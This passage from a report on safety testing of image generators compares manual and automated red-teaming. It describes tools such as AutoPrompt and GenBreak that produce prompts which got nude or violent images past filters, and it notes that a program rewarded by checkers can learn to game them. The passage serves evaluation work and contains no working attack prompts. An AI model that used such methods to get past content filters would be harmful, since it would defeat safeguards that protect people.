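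CARE expects the testers to come from the technology industry and child protection charities. Academic researchers would benefit only if the regulations included them. Limiting the number of testers is reasonable, since a broad exemption would give offenders an easy excuse, but it means few people could check a developer's claims. For example, most readers of Black Forest Labs' report on FLUX.2 have no lawful way to repeat its tests for sexual images of children.

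Permission under British law doesn't protect a tester elsewhere. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appear to show real children. The next year, Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of children, which applies whether or not the child exists. Other federal law covers images altered to show an identifiable child. These distinctions are little help to a tester, who can't know what a prompt will produce until the image exists or be sure whether a court would consider it obscene.

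### What automated testing costs and achieves

Programs can now write prompts and judge the results with little human work. OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 covered 10,056 images, with ten AI judgements for each. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues took about 44 seconds per pair. At that speed, people would have needed more than 1,200 hours to make as many judgements as the OpenAI test.

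Other researchers have trained language models to write the prompts. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their program on four image generators that had been adapted to avoid unsafe content, with a word filter on the prompts. They started from requests that had failed and made three images with each new prompt. Depending on the generator, 31% to 71% of the prompts succeeded for nudity and 21% to 74% for violence.

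Liu and colleagues also report that their program writes prompts nearly a thousand times faster than earlier automated methods. They don't compare it with people writing prompts by hand, and the program needs training before it reaches that speed. Their paper defines a prompt as successful if none of its three images is unsafe. This definition is reversed, since the results make sense only if they counted prompts with at least one unsafe image.

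*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained its program on open models and then tried the program's prompts on three commercial services. With one attempt per prompt, 70%, 30% and 47% of the prompts got past the services' filters and produced images that automatic checkers rated as nude. The researchers trained a separate program for each open image generator and each kind of harm, so covering all 17 concepts could take considerably more work than these results suggest.

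The success rates of automated testing are not clearly higher than those of hand-written prompts. Mustafa and colleagues reported 49% to 74% for plain rewording, although the services and judges were different and some of their figures contain errors. The main advantage of automated testing is volume. A program can try thousands of prompts overnight. It can also send the same prompts to the next version of the filter.

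Judging images automatically makes the results easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate. The proprietary checkers in *Adversarial Nibbler* missed 41% of violent images, and a test that relies on such a checker will make a filter look safer than it is. A checker that flags harmless images will make the filter look less safe than it is.

A checker's mistakes are a greater risk when a program learns from the same checker that later judges it. Wang and colleagues rewarded their program for producing images that three checkers rated as harmful, then measured its success with the same checkers. If a checker for dogs misclassified brown rugs as dogs, a program trained this way might learn to request rugs, and its measured success rate would rise even if no pictures of dogs got past the filter. Using three checkers makes this less likely because several of them would have to misclassify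 the same image. Having people judge a random sample of the images would show whether this had happened.

Automatic checkers do not remove the disagreement between judges either. Rastogi and colleagues compared trained raters with two checkers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, on the 1,000 pairs from the competition. The raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe, while ShieldGemma flagged 25% and LlavaGuard flagged 34%. But the three sets of labels differed on 40% of the pairs, and agreed on only 9% as unsafe and 51% as safe.

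The researchers also asked a small language model that can read images to rate the pairs as people would. The correlation between its scores and people's was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to about 0.23 when they told the model which group of people to imitate. This model couldn't have replaced the human raters, though a larger one might do better.

Programs can also lose the natural wording that makes manual tests realistic. A person might produce a harmful image by accident with an ordinary request, but a program that searches only for the highest success rate isn't designed to find such requests. Liu and colleagues penalised unlikely sequences of words to make their prompts more readable, but this doesn't ensure that a real user would write them.

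### Combining people and programs

A program can build on what people have already found. Rando and colleagues discovered prompt dilution by hand. Wang and colleagues later included it among the strategies they gave their program, which produced many variations of it.

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) systematically expanded a set of prompts written by people. They selected 1,000 prompts from the *Adversarial Nibbler* competition, 250 for each of four kinds of harm, and identified seven strategies in participants' explanations. Four language models then wrote variations of each prompt. A clustering program kept 28 distinct variations of each prompt, although the language models sometimes refused to write any, which left 27,650 new prompts.

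The expansion took about 12 hours of computing time, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months. The researchers ran the new prompts on five image generators and got more than 138,000 images, almost exactly as many as the coverage calculation requires. They didn't spread the images over 17 concepts and 27 languages, so the test doesn't provide the same coverage, but it shows that producing this many images is no longer difficult.

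The new prompts also mentioned more places and groups of people, with 535 different names compared with 58 in the original set. Some of this increase was inevitable, because the new set was about 28 times as large. The researchers also measured Shannon entropy, which takes into account how evenly a text uses different names. If *pᵢ* is the share of mentions that name *i* receives, the entropy is

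$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and 2 to the power of *H* is the number of equally common names that would give the same value. The entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48, which corresponds to an increase from about 39 equally common names to about 179. That is a real gain in variety, but naming a place doesn't mean that the prompt reflects how people there write or what they find offensive. Quaye and colleagues warn that language models trained mostly on English may fall back on stereotypes.

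It is less clear whether the expanded prompts work as well as the originals. The researchers measured the share of images that each of three checkers flagged:

| Checker | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 41% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 15% | 36% |
| Q16 | 18% | 12% |

These figures count an image that Stable Diffusion's filter flags as a success, although the filter would have blocked it, so they are not bypass rates. The checkers also give conflicting results on which set is more harmful. NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter both look for nudity, yet one flagged a smaller share of images after the expansion and the other a much larger share. For prompts that the language models wrote without a human example, NudeNet flagged 51% of the images and Stable Diffusion's filter only 1.5%. A gap that large reflects differences between the checkers more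 than the content of the prompts, and someone would have to look at a sample of the images to resolve it.

*Adversarial Nibbler* recommends that people judge at least some of the images when a developer uses its prompts as a test. They don't need to judge many to correct a program's count. Suppose a program checks 10,000 images that have passed a dog filter and finds dogs in 1,000 of them. People look at a random 300 of those and confirm 270, or 90%. They also look at 300 of the other 9,000 and find three dogs that the program missed, or 1%. The corrected estimate is

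$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 9{,}000 = 990$$

dogs, based on 600 human judgements instead of 10,000.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the images that the program classified as harmless. Three dogs in 300 images are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the program could have missed between 30 and 260 dogs. The testers would do best to use any additional time to check more of those images by hand, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.
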